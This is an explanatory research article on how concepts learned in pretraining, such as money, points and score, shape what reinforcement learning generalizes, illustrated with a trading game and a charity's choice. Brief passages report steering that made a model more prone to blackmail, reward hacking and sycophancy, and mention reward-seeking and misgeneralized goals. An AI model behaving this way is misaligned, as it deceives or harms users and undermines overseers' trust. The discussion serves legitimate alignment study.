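# How concepts learned in pretraining, such as money, points and score, shape what reinforcement learning generalizes

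## Reward, displayed points and concepts inside a language model

Large language models learn from text what money, points and scores are before developers train them with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a grader scores the model's outputs and an algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more likely. This often also changes the model's behavior in situations that the training didn't include. It is an open question whether the concepts a model already has influence which situations are affected.

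Suppose a developer rewards a model for earning money in a simulated trading game, and a charity later asks the same model whether to put a bequest into a fundraising campaign or into its night shelter. The game may have made the model care more about money. Here, "care more" means that the model recommends the more lucrative option more often when something else of value is at stake, and it implies nothing about feelings.

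### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training algorithm compares this prediction with the token that came next, then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token slightly more probable. Nobody gives the model a definition of money, but it predicts bank statements, novels about divorce and football reports better if it represents, in some form, that people can owe money and that points decide who wins.

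Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from the pretrained model, usually after a stage in which the model imitates example answers. In RL, the model writes its own answers instead of copying examples, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) assigns each answer a number, called the reward. Researchers call the model a policy, which means a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation.

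The results of RL depend measurably on what a model did before it. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained several small open models to produce one line from a film, rewarding only the exact line. Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.52% of samples before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.48% and reached only 10.0%. Qwen3-8B never produced the line, so it never earned a reward and stayed at zero. After ordinary imitation training raised its rate to 42.8%, the same RL took it to 100%.

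Partial credit makes RL less dependent on pretraining. When the grader also rewarded near misses, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. On a single competition mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 3.92% correct to 10.2% with all-or-nothing rewards and to 92.2% with credit for intermediate steps. Pretraining therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on what RL can achieve, but RL still builds on what the model learned there. For example, RL on a trading game changes a model that already connects money with wages, rent, greed and generosity.

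### How a reward changes the parameters

The simplest form of the algorithm, the policy gradient, makes this change after each sampled answer:

Δθ = η·A·∇log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters and Δθ for the change to them. The situation s is the text so far, and the action a is what the model writes next, either one token or a whole answer. π(a|s) is the probability that the model gives to a in situation s. The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, which lists how fast the logarithm of that probability rises as each parameter increases. Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient makes the action more likely. The learning rate η is a small positive number that keeps each step short. The advantage A is how much better or worse the action was than expected. The update makes the action more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, and it doesn't change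 the model if A is zero.

The log-probability of a long answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so one value of A for the whole answer scales every token's gradient. If the model wrote three paragraphs of reasoning before placing a profitable trade, training makes those paragraphs more likely as well as the trade.

The algorithm computes the advantage by subtracting a baseline from the reward. One common baseline is the average reward over a group of answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model answers one trading prompt four times, the reward is the profit in dollars, and the average reward is 10.

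| Sampled answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys early, sells at the peak | 30 | +20 | +1.41 |
| Buys early, sells too soon | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys late, sells at the peak | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys late, sells at a loss | −10 | −20 | −1.41 |

The first answer becomes more likely and the last less likely. The two middle trades made a profit but produce no update, because their profit only equaled the group's average. If all four had earned 30 dollars, none would have changed the model.

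The last column uses the method from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which divides each difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question and used a learning rate of three millionths. Its full algorithm also clips large updates and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. During training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

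If the table recorded profits in cents instead of dollars, every reward would be a hundred times larger, and the standard deviation would be too, so the last column would stay the same. Renaming the units points or acorns would not change it either. Nothing in A refers to money. The word "dollars" can enter the update only through s and a, the text the model read and wrote, since the algorithm computes the gradient on that text. The wording may also change which answers the model tries in the first place. For the charity question, this means that if the concept of money shapes what the training teaches, it does so through the text.

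### The reward, the display and the goal

In everyday talk about "rewarding a model", people conflate a number in the training code, a quantity in the model's text, and an aim the model may or may not acquire.

Strictly speaking, the reward is the number in the code, and the model need not see it. Sam Ringer's essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* explains that the model acts, a separate procedure then scores the actions, and gradient descent changes the parameters. Ringer says RL is more like breeding from the dogs that sit on command than giving dogs biscuits for sitting. His essay restates an earlier one, *Reward is not the optimization target*, which proposes replacing the suggestive word "reward" with "cognition-updater".

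Reinforcement learning can train a model without showing it the reward. In DeepSeek's training, the template around each question told the model to reason between one pair of tags and answer between another. A rule-based grader added a reward for a correct answer to a reward for using the tags properly, but the template did not contain the word "reward" or mention points or a score. The maze prompt in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han et al., 2026) is simpler still. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reproduces the prompt, which gives the model's coordinates and the symbol on each neighbouring square, then asks for a compass direction. One symbol brought a positive reward, another a negative one, and a third a very small penalty per step. The model could learn which was which only through the changes that training made to its parameters.

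A displayed reward is a quantity named in the text, such as a bank balance or a running score. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a text maze in which the prompt states what the tiles are worth and a gust of wind carries the player onto one of them. In some versions, a message then reports the change, either as a number (+15 or −15) or as a sentence about fifteen points gained or lost. Most of the models in the study had not been trained in the maze, so they read about points that no algorithm used to update them, the reverse of DeepSeek's setup.

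A trading game would normally have both displayed points and a reward, and the two can differ. The screen might show profit while the grader rewards only trades that obey the rules. A designer could also print the grader's actual number in the model's text, and then the displayed points and the reward would be the same.

A goal is also different from the reward, and the reward does not determine which goal a model learns. Ringer gives the example of an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who rewarded a video-game agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran right. It could have learned either goal, because going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training.

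The trading game leaves even more possibilities for what a model might learn. A model could earn the same rewards by buying whenever a price dips, by raising whatever balance the screen shows, by doing well at any task the prompt sets, or by producing what it thinks the grader wants. (Whether models come to pursue reward itself is disputed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), introduces a way to measure whether they do.) Unlike a habit of buying dips, a disposition to increase sums of money has an obvious bearing on a night shelter. Researchers cannot tell from training scores alone which of these the model has learned, so they also test its behaviour in new situations and look inside the network.

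### Concept vectors and steering

For each token a language model processes, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. Activations change with the text, while the model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. Many interpretability researchers treat a concept as a direction in the space of activations, with the activations lying further along that direction the more the concept bears on the text.

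The usual way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from another. Collect N texts that contain the concept and M texts that lack it, run both sets through the model, and record the activations h at one chosen layer. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) gives the formula:

v = (1/N) Σ h(yᵢ⁺) − (1/M) Σ h(yⱼ⁻)

The plus sign marks texts with the concept, the minus sign marks texts without it, and v is the concept vector. Suppose a toy model has three activations, which average (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) over sentences such as "the winner received fifty dollars" and (0.1, 0.2, 0.4) over the same sentences with acorns in place of dollars. Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (0.8, 0, 0.1) and cancels out what the sentences share, the winning and the receiving.

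The comparison texts determine which concepts v captures. If the second set had consisted of weather reports, v would have mixed money with winning, and perhaps with good news in general. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the two sets often also differ in length, syntax or task framing, so the vector may encode those differences instead of the intended concept. Using many pairs reduces the effect of quirks in single sentences, but it cannot remove a consistent difference between the two sets. The earliest method, Activation Addition, used a single pair; *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes later methods that average over many.

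Researchers have built such vectors for quite abstract concepts. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 read stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they took the average activations on its stories and subtracted the average on the other emotions' stories. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) is closer to the charity example. It derives an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from pairs of responses. Another model rated each response from 0 to 100 for altruism, and the average included only pairs with one response at 50 or above and the other below 50. Han and colleagues used maze runs instead of descriptive text. They took the average activations on runs that ended on the rewarded symbol and subtracted the average on the other runs.

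A finished vector has two uses. Projecting new activations onto it gives a reading of how strongly the concept is present, and a researcher could take that reading before and after the trading game, on the same charity question. The other use is steering, which adds the vector to the activations while the model writes:

h′ = h + α·v

The strength α sets how much of the vector is added, and subtracting the vector moves the activations the opposite way. The model's parameters don't change, so the effect ends when the addition stops. Steering tests whether the direction can influence behaviour. Williams reports that adding the vector for "desperate" made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to resort to blackmail and to reward hacking (getting a high reward by a route the designers did not intend), while adding "loving" made it more sycophantic. If adding a money vector shifted the charity's advice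 towards fundraising, that would show that the direction can affect such advice. However, Li and colleagues found that a direction that works when added is not always one the model ordinarily relies on.

### A weak and a strong form of the claim

The weak form of the claim is that concepts shared between a training environment and another situation influence what generalizes from one to the other. If the dollars in the trading game were renamed acorns and nothing else changed, the trained model's advice to the charity should differ measurably. The weak form does not specify the size or direction of the difference. A model trained on dollars might recommend the fundraising campaign more strongly, or its advice might differ only when the charity's question looks like a balance sheet.

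The strong form of the claim is that rewarding a behaviour tied to a concept shifts behaviour in the same direction wherever the concept appears. If so, the model would give more weight to money at the charity, when helping siblings divide an inheritance, and when advising a nurse choosing between two jobs. One well-measured exception would count against the strong form, but the weak form could still hold with many exceptions.

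A direct test would train two copies of one pretrained model on the same trading game, with the same prices, grader and reward numbers. One copy would read about dollars and the other about acorns. A third copy would skip the game, to help separate the effect of the word from the effect of learning to trade. Few experiments change only the name of the reward, and most of the available evidence is indirect. Han and colleagues argue that RL in their maze drew on a representation already present in the base model. This favours the idea behind the weak form, but their maze contained neither money nor points, and the representation concerns how well or badly things are going in general.

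The effects of training can also be mostly limited to tasks like the ones it used. Clay and colleagues gave one OLMo 3 model random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths word problems, fell from 86% to about 32%, while its score fell only from about 65% to 62% on a test of general knowledge and from about 79% to 77% on a test of instruction-following. With random rewards on 10,000 mixed prompts, all three scores collapsed. A random reward favours no concept, so these runs can't be used to decide between the two forms. They do show that the range of training prompts can determine how broadly training affects a model, so any comparison of dollars with acorns would have to hold that range fixed.

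## Why rewarding one behaviour changes others that share a concept

The expectation that dollars and acorns would leave a model with different habits rests on three premises. First, RL must mostly adjust features that pretraining built, since otherwise the model's existing concept of money would not affect what it learns. A feature here is any property of the text that the model's activations represent, and a concept vector is one way to locate it. Second, an update made on one text must also change behaviour on other texts, with a larger change when the texts share more features. Third, when a rewarded situation contains several features, such as money, haggling and a countdown clock, money must receive a fair part of the credit.

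The premise about spreading is close to a theorem. The other two depend on experiments, most of them on models trained to solve mathematics problems or agents trained to walk through mazes.

### RL mostly reuses existing features

A direct way to test how much RL needs to build is to freeze nearly all of the model and see whether RL still works. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze every original parameter and added one trainable vector per layer to the activations at every token. For Llama-3.1-8B, this meant training about 131,000 parameters while eight billion stayed frozen. They trained the vectors with RL, rewarding each correct answer in the required box. The resulting steering vectors come from RL instead of from averages.

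A vector of this kind is the same for every problem and every word, so anything in an answer that depends on the particular problem must come from the frozen network. The vector can only change how strongly the network's existing computations respond. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues repeated the training with a harder set of six mathematics tests in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025). The table gives the percentage of correct answers from both studies.

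| Model | Test | Before RL | RL on vectors only | RL on all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six tests, average | 14.3 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Six tests, average | 11.7 | 25.8 | 26.4 |

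On the six tests, the vectors recovered about 97% of full training's gain for the Qwen model and 96% for the Llama model. These figures are somewhat inflated because the starting scores come from sampling, in which the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. When the untrained models always wrote their most probable token, Qwen scored 24.8 and Llama scored 21.5, so a third of the Qwen gain and two thirds of the Llama gain were available without any training. Some of the rise from 0.6% on GSM8K may also come from learning to put the answer in the box.

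*Small Vectors, Big Effects* also reports that a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave about half of full training's gain. Its main effect was to make the model begin its solution with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. For Llama the word was "Step", and the effect was smaller. The model is certainly reusing a way of opening a worked solution that it learned in pretraining, but that is much less than a concept. Vectors at other layers gave larger gains, which no such simple trick explains.

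The number of trained parameters can go much lower. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) built fixed random adjustments from the strongest directions in the model's own weight matrices, and training chose only how much of each to apply. With 13 trained numbers, which take up 26 bytes, RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers, reached only 83% with the same 13 numbers. In a second set of runs, with a different training framework and harder problems, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raised that to 91.8%. Some of the first gain therefore probably came from answer format. But average accuracy across six tests still rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion parameters were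 trained. 26 bytes seem too few to hold a new mathematical concept, so the network must already have had most of what it needed.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared the internal features of a base model with those of two fully trained copies, one trained with RL and the other with SFT on the same mathematics data. They used a sparse crosscoder, a separate network that learns a common list of features from which it can rebuild the activations of several models. A feature's share in a trained model is its size there divided by the sum of its sizes in the trained and base models. A share of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a share of 1 means only the trained model has it.

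Most features had a share near 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT also produced a substantial number above 0.8 and made some of the base model's features disappear, while RL produced very few at either extreme. The models' scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, are consistent with this. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training and 76.1% after RL on mathematics, but only 30.1% after SFT. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 20.1% to 50.5% with RL and was nearly unchanged at 19.6% with SFT.

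The same study tried to find the features responsible for improvement outside mathematics. It collected questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model got wrong, then looked for features that were more active in the RL model on these questions in all five non-mathematical tests. It found 50 in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the test. Turning them up in the base models made those models answer 12.5% to 56% of the questions correctly.

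This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose questions on which the RL model scored 100% and the base model scored zero, so any disturbance could only lower the first score and raise the second. On a question with four options, a base model that switched at random from its wrong answer to one of the other three would be right a third of the time. Qwen3-4B's gains range from 21 to 38 points, and most are around that level. Qwen2.5-7B's 56-point gain on a science test is well above it. The finding that RL leaves most features in place doesn't depend on these interventions and seems more reliable.

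RL mostly reuses what a model learned in pretraining, but it can also extend it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. After pretraining on problems of two to ten steps, RL on problems of 11 to 14 steps enabled models to solve problems they had previously failed in all 128 attempts. RL on problems within the pretraining range only made the models more reliable at what they could already do.

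Another experiment in that study changed little more than the wording of problems. The same arithmetic can appear in a story about animals in zoos or one about teachers in schools. The researchers pretrained models on problems of every length in one story but only the simplest problems in the other, then ran RL on an equal mixture of both. RL failed to teach the longer problems in the second story when that story had been almost absent from pretraining, but succeeded when it had made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, with gains of up to 60 percentage points. The name of a quantity can thus matter simply because a model has read more about one thing than another. A dollar game and an acorn game might differ for the same reason, so anyone comparing them would have to check that both models learned the game equally well.

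All of these experiments measure reasoning skill by testing whether a model gets sums right. None tests the model's goals, for example by examining what it recommends when money conflicts with something else of value. Han and colleagues' maze study is more relevant, because RL there drew on an existing representation of how well things are going. It is still an assumption that RL on a trading game would reuse the concept of money the way RL on mathematics reuses habits of checking and deriving.

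### An update spreads in proportion to gradient overlap

Suppose the model makes a trade a in situation s, and the grader rewards it. Let s′ be the charity's question and a′ the recommendation to fund the campaign. The training algorithm computes its update from the trade alone. But the probability of the trade and the probability of the recommendation depend on the same parameters θ, so the update can change both.

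For a small change Δθ in the parameters, any smooth function of θ changes by approximately its gradient times Δθ. Applied to the log-probability of the recommendation, this gives:

Δlog π(a′|s′) ≈ ⟨∇log π(a′|s′), Δθ⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The policy gradient sets Δθ = η·A·∇log π(a|s). Substituting this in gives:

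Δlog π(a′|s′) ≈ η·A·⟨∇log π(a|s), ∇log π(a′|s′)⟩

The inner product on the right is the gradient overlap. If the parameter changes that favour the trade also tend to favour the campaign, the overlap is positive, and rewarding the trade makes the recommendation more likely. With a negative overlap, the recommendation becomes less likely, and with zero overlap its probability does not change, to this approximation. Punishing the trade, with a negative A, reverses the direction of these changes.

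A real update combines many samples. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives the corresponding formula for RL on language models, in which the change at any one prompt is a sum over the training samples, each weighted by its reward and by its overlap with that prompt. The formula's error for a single update grows with the square of the learning rate, which is usually tiny. But the gradients change over thousands of steps, so an overlap measured at the start may not hold at the end. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) gives some evidence that overlaps often hold fairly well in ordinary fine-tuning. In its experiments on 14 language tasks, none involving RL, fine-tuning often behaved as if the overlaps were fixed, provided that the task took the form of filling in a missing word.

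The formula makes no mention of concepts. To see where they enter, consider a single weight matrix and a single token. The gradient for that matrix is the product of two vectors. One is h, the activations that the matrix receives. The other is δ, which describes how the matrix's output would have to change to make the chosen token more likely. For two texts, the overlap then splits into two factors:

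overlap = (h·h′) × (δ·δ′)

A shared concept makes h·h′ larger, because a trade in dollars and a question about a bequest both move the activations along the money direction. But δ·δ′ still depends on what the model does in each case. If "sell" and "fund the campaign" require similar changes in the matrix's output, rewarding one makes the other more likely. If they require opposite changes, rewarding the trade makes "fund the campaign" less likely, even though both texts are about money. This is a serious problem for the strong form of the claim, which requires δ·δ′ to be positive wherever the concept appears. The weak form only requires it to be nonzero somewhere.

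Another difficulty is that h·h′ is often large for texts with nothing in common. Tomihari compared the final-layer activations of different samples and found an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Part of every update therefore affects the model's output on almost every text. Tomihari proves that, if these similarities are never negative, this part of the update always favours the token that the model wrote in training, whatever the new context. A rewarded "sell" would become somewhat more likely in the charity's text and in a recipe for soup. The same would happen if the game used acorns instead of money, so a general increase in a word's probability after training is not evidence that the concept of money had any effect.

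The overlap also suggests a test that doesn't require training the model. Researchers could compute the gradients for a set of trades in dollars, for the same trades in acorns, and for recommendations to the charity. If the gradients for the dollar trades overlapped no more with those for the charity recommendations than the gradients for the acorn trades did, the concept of money could have little effect in the first steps of training.

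### A worked example with three features

A policy with three parameters shows how this works. Suppose that each situation offers a larger and a smaller sum, and let x record whether the situation involves money, negotiation and charity, in that order. Haggling over a price is (1,1,0), and a charity deciding about a bequest is (1,0,1). The case (0,0,1) is a charity decision without money, say between a larger and a smaller delivery of blankets. The policy has one weight per feature, and the log-odds of taking the larger sum are w·x. This means that its probability is

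p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x))

All the weights start at zero, so the policy takes the larger sum half the time in every situation. The gradient of log p is (1 − p)·x. Now the policy takes the larger sum while haggling, and the grader rewards it, with η = 2 and A = 1:

Δw = 2 · 1 · (1 − 0.5) · (1,1,0) = (1,1,0)

The weights become (1,1,0). In the haggling case, w·x is now 2 and the probability is 0.88. In the bequest case, w·x is 1 and the probability is 0.73, although the policy was never trained on charities. The blankets case shares no feature with haggling over money, so its probability stays at 0.50.

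Next, the policy takes the larger sum in the bequest case and the grader penalizes it, with A = −1:

Δw = 2 · (−1) · (1 − 0.73) · (1,0,1) = (−0.54, 0, −0.54)

The weights are now (0.46, 1, −0.54), and the probabilities of taking the larger sum have moved as follows.

| Situation | Features | Start | After the reward for haggling | After the penalty on the bequest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haggling over money | (1,1,0) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
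| Bequest to a charity | (1,0,1) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Money only | (1,0,0) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Negotiation only | (0,1,0) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Blankets for a charity | (0,0,1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The penalty corrected the bequest case, but it also lowered the money-only case from 0.73 to 0.61. The policy even became less inclined to take the larger delivery of blankets, which nobody had objected to. One counterexample can't tell the policy whether the trouble was money, charity or the two together, so the update spreads the blame over both. (Designers can choose counterexamples deliberately to limit what a reward teaches.)

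The overlap formula is only a rough approximation with η = 2 because the steps are far larger than in real training. For the bequest case, it predicts that the first update raises the log-probability by 0.50, but the actual rise is 0.38. With η = 0.02, the predicted rise is 0.00500 and the actual rise is 0.00499.

The example can also model the comparison of dollars with acorns. If acorns don't activate the money feature, haggling over them is (0,1,0). The same rewarded update then gives weights of (0,1,0) and leaves the bequest case at 0.50, against 0.73 for dollars. But a model that reads about acorns being bought, sold and saved would presumably treat them as a sort of currency. If they activate the money feature at 0.6 of its usual strength, the bequest case rises to 0.65. A small measured difference between the two words might therefore mean that the concept of money hardly matters,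 or that it matters a lot and the acorn game activates it too. Measuring the money direction in both games would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Features compete for credit

In the example, money and negotiation received equal credit because both had a strength of 1. Real features differ in strength. If money had a strength of 2 in the haggling case, x would be (2,1,0), and the rewarded update would give weights of (2,1,0). Money would contribute 2 × 2 = 4 to the log-odds, and negotiation would contribute 1. Doubling a feature's strength quadruples its contribution because the update doubles the feature's weight, and the policy then multiplies that weight by the doubled strength.

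The size of the update also depends on what the policy has already learned. Suppose earlier training had left it with weights of (4,0,0). It would already take the larger sum in 98% of haggling cases, and a further reward would raise the weight on negotiation by only 0.04, instead of 1, because the money feature already accounts for the rewarded behaviour. Psychologists who study conditioning in animals call this blocking.

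*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) gave the first evidence of such competition in RL on language models. Cruz, Pona and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early model, to continue film reviews, with a reward that depended on a target feature in the prompt. In one task, the prompt began with a rating out of ten, and the model earned its reward by writing positive text if the rating was above six and negative text otherwise. A second, spurious feature, the word "review" before the rating, had no effect on the reward but accompanied the target feature in training, so the model could do well by relying on either.

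The researchers measured how easily a simple classifier could detect each feature in the pretrained model's activations. They then tested the trained model on prompts that contained one feature without the other. The easier the target feature was to detect compared with the spurious one, the more the model relied on the target.

When the spurious feature was easier to extract than the target, the model needed counterexamples, which are training prompts that contain the spurious feature without the target. It needed none for the most extractable targets. Counterexamples had to make up 1% of the training prompts in one task, 5% in the rating task, and 50% in a task that depended on counting spaces. These shares were enough for the model to ignore the spurious feature when it appeared alone, but often not enough for it to respond correctly to the target alone, which never occurred in training.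 In most tasks, the model had learned that the spurious feature was unreliable without learning what the grader rewarded.

If this carries over to larger models, a model trained on a trading game will probably rely on money, since it must be among the easiest features to extract from a page of prices and balances. That is an extrapolation from GPT-2 and from pairs of mostly superficial features. The study also left out training runs that failed to reach a good policy, and it tested which features a model uses as cues for writing positive or negative text, not which ones it tries to obtain.

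### Goals that maze agents carry to new objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied features of the goal an agent pursues. Their agents were small image-processing networks with 4.8 million parameters. Each agent saw a picture of an 8-by-8 maze and moved one square at a time. Each maze contained a goal object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every step that didn't reach it. Each training stage lasted three million steps, during which the maze changed constantly but the goal object stayed the same.

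The goals combined three colours (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in succession. Some also trained with a distractor, an object that brought no reward. In all, there were 298 agents. Each was tested in 276 environments, one for each pair of 24 objects, some of which had a new colour or shape. Brown and Young ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

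The training didn't determine how an agent should choose between, for example, a blue cross and a red ring, so the agent could have wandered about at random. Brown and Young tested whether agents had consistent preferences by giving every object a score for each agent, as in chess ratings, with a larger difference in scores meaning a more lopsided preference. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the agent reached the higher-scoring object more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects that they had never had to choose between in training.

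Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. The cross had the strongest influence and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were black too. A feature's influence also depended on which other feature it was paired with. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses much more strongly than red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Both had earned every reward by reaching something red, but only the second learned to pursue red things in general. This suggests that the presence of dollars in the trading game isn't enough to predict how broadly an agent will pursue money. If a game has a more conspicuous feature, the agent may mostly learn to pursue that instead.

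Agents kept preferences from earlier goals after training on new ones. An agent trained to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew, and it learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. We would expect this from blocking, because pursuing red things already brought the agent to its new goal.

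The order of the two stages mattered for the same reason. Reversing them could change an agent's preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature, and crosses often counted for much less if they came second. Brown and Young found no strong order effect when the goals had nothing in common.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also tried to predict these preferences from an agent's training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, w, and simulates how RL would change them. It resembles the three-feature example above, with one addition. If φ lists an object's features, the agent's value for the object is

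v = φ·Sw

where S is a table of numbers that allows some features to gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. The simulated agent reaches an object, instead of nothing, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)). In each stage, the method adjusts w to make the agent reach its goal, and the final w of one stage is the starting point of the next. One set of 57 fitted numbers, including S, serves for all 298 agents.

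If w starts at zero and a stage of training runs to completion on a goal φ, the value of another object φ′ as a fraction of the goal's own value is

(φ′·SSᵀφ) / (φ·SSᵀφ)

The matrix SSᵀ acts as a measure of similarity, as gradient overlap does, but Brown and Young inferred it from behaviour. The fitted entry for a feature paired with itself is 8.88 for the cross, 4.52 for red, 3.50 for the diamond and 1.59 for black. The entries for pairs of different features are mostly small.

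For an agent trained on a red cross, the formula predicts that a blue cross has 63% of the red cross's value (7.87/12.57, using the fitted entries) and a red plus only 29%. For an agent trained on a red diamond, it predicts 42% for a blue diamond and 73% for a red plus. The formula reproduces the reversal in the agents' behaviour with a single fixed strength for red. Red counts for more when paired with a diamond because the diamond is weaker than the cross.

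The full method correctly predicted the direction of preference in 87.71% of cases when the possible outcomes included reaching neither object, and in 79.03% when Brown and Young considered only the choice between the two objects. Both figures are for predictions from training history, whereas the 89.73% above came from scores fitted to each agent's own choices.

Brown and Young compared versions of the method by their average prediction error, the divergence between predicted and observed choices. Random guessing had an error of 0.368 and the full method 0.151. A version that used only the last stage of training was clearly worse, at 0.204. A version that included both stages but not their order reached 0.153, almost as good as the full method. The agents' whole training history therefore mattered a lot. The order effects were real but explained little of the overall variation. The method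 also worked on a kind of training it had not been fitted to. When they fitted it only to agents with one goal, its error on agents with two was 0.185, about half that of random guessing.

These results come from one network design and one family of mazes, with a single run for each training history. The preference for shape over colour is a known tendency of this type of image network, so there is no reason to expect the same ranking elsewhere. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. A language model might value money in a game but not at a deathbed, which a sum of separate feature values could not represent.

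Most importantly, the agents had no language pretraining. Their parameters started out random, so red meant nothing to them beyond what they learned in the mazes. The study shows that the effects of reward can spread through shared features, and that some features gain influence over behaviour at the expense of others, but it can't show that a feature carries over meaning from earlier training. A language model already associates money with wages, debts, theft and generosity before it receives its first reward, and the maze results can't be used to predict which of these associations an update would strengthen.

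## What money, points and score each mean to a model

A trading game can show the same result as 40 dollars, 40 points or a score of 40. The reward and the best way to play are the same in all three versions. But people write about money, points and scores in different ways, so a model trained on their writing probably links each with different behavior. If RL strengthens those links, the three versions should teach the model different habits.

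### Three concepts and what each predicts

People hold money, exchange it and use it for other ends. Forty dollars can buy dinner, pay off a debt or be given as a gift, and it stays useful after the deal that produced it. In text, money appears alongside wants of every kind and the things people do to get it, such as working, saving, bargaining and stealing.

Points are a tally kept within a game. The rules set how players earn them, and the totals usually determine who is ahead. Points lose their use when the game ends. Even during the game, whether forty points is a good total depends on how many the opponent has.

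A score is a judgement of performance against a standard, made by someone or something such as a teacher or a test program. Unlike a sum of money, a score can therefore be wrong, as when an essay deserves a higher one than it got.

The English words don't match these concepts exactly. A football score is a tally of goals, so it belongs with points, and airline loyalty points buy flights, so they are a kind of money. The word is only a cue to the concept, and the rest of the text can indicate a different one.

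From each concept we can derive a prediction about the charity that must choose between a fundraising campaign and its night shelter.

| Concept in the training game | Habit that RL might strengthen | Advice to the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Acquisitiveness: getting more and keeping it | Run the campaign, which brings in more |
| Points | Competitive play: getting ahead under the rules | Do whatever puts the charity ahead of its rivals |
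| Score | Attention to evaluation: finding out what the judge wants | Do whatever inspectors will rate highest |

Simple choices can distinguish these habits. Suppose a model can take 55 for itself and leave 30 for another player, or take 50 and leave 10. An acquisitive model chooses the first option because 55 is more than 50. A competitive model chooses the second because its lead is 40 instead of 25. A researcher could test for attention to evaluation by posing the same choice twice and mentioning in only one version that an examiner will mark the answer. Acquisitiveness and competitiveness alone would not make the two answers differ.

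These predictions are based on how people use the words, and RL might strengthen something else. More is usually better for all three quantities, and the maze study by Han and colleagues, in which neutral symbols brought the reward, suggests that this shared meaning may explain some of the generalization.

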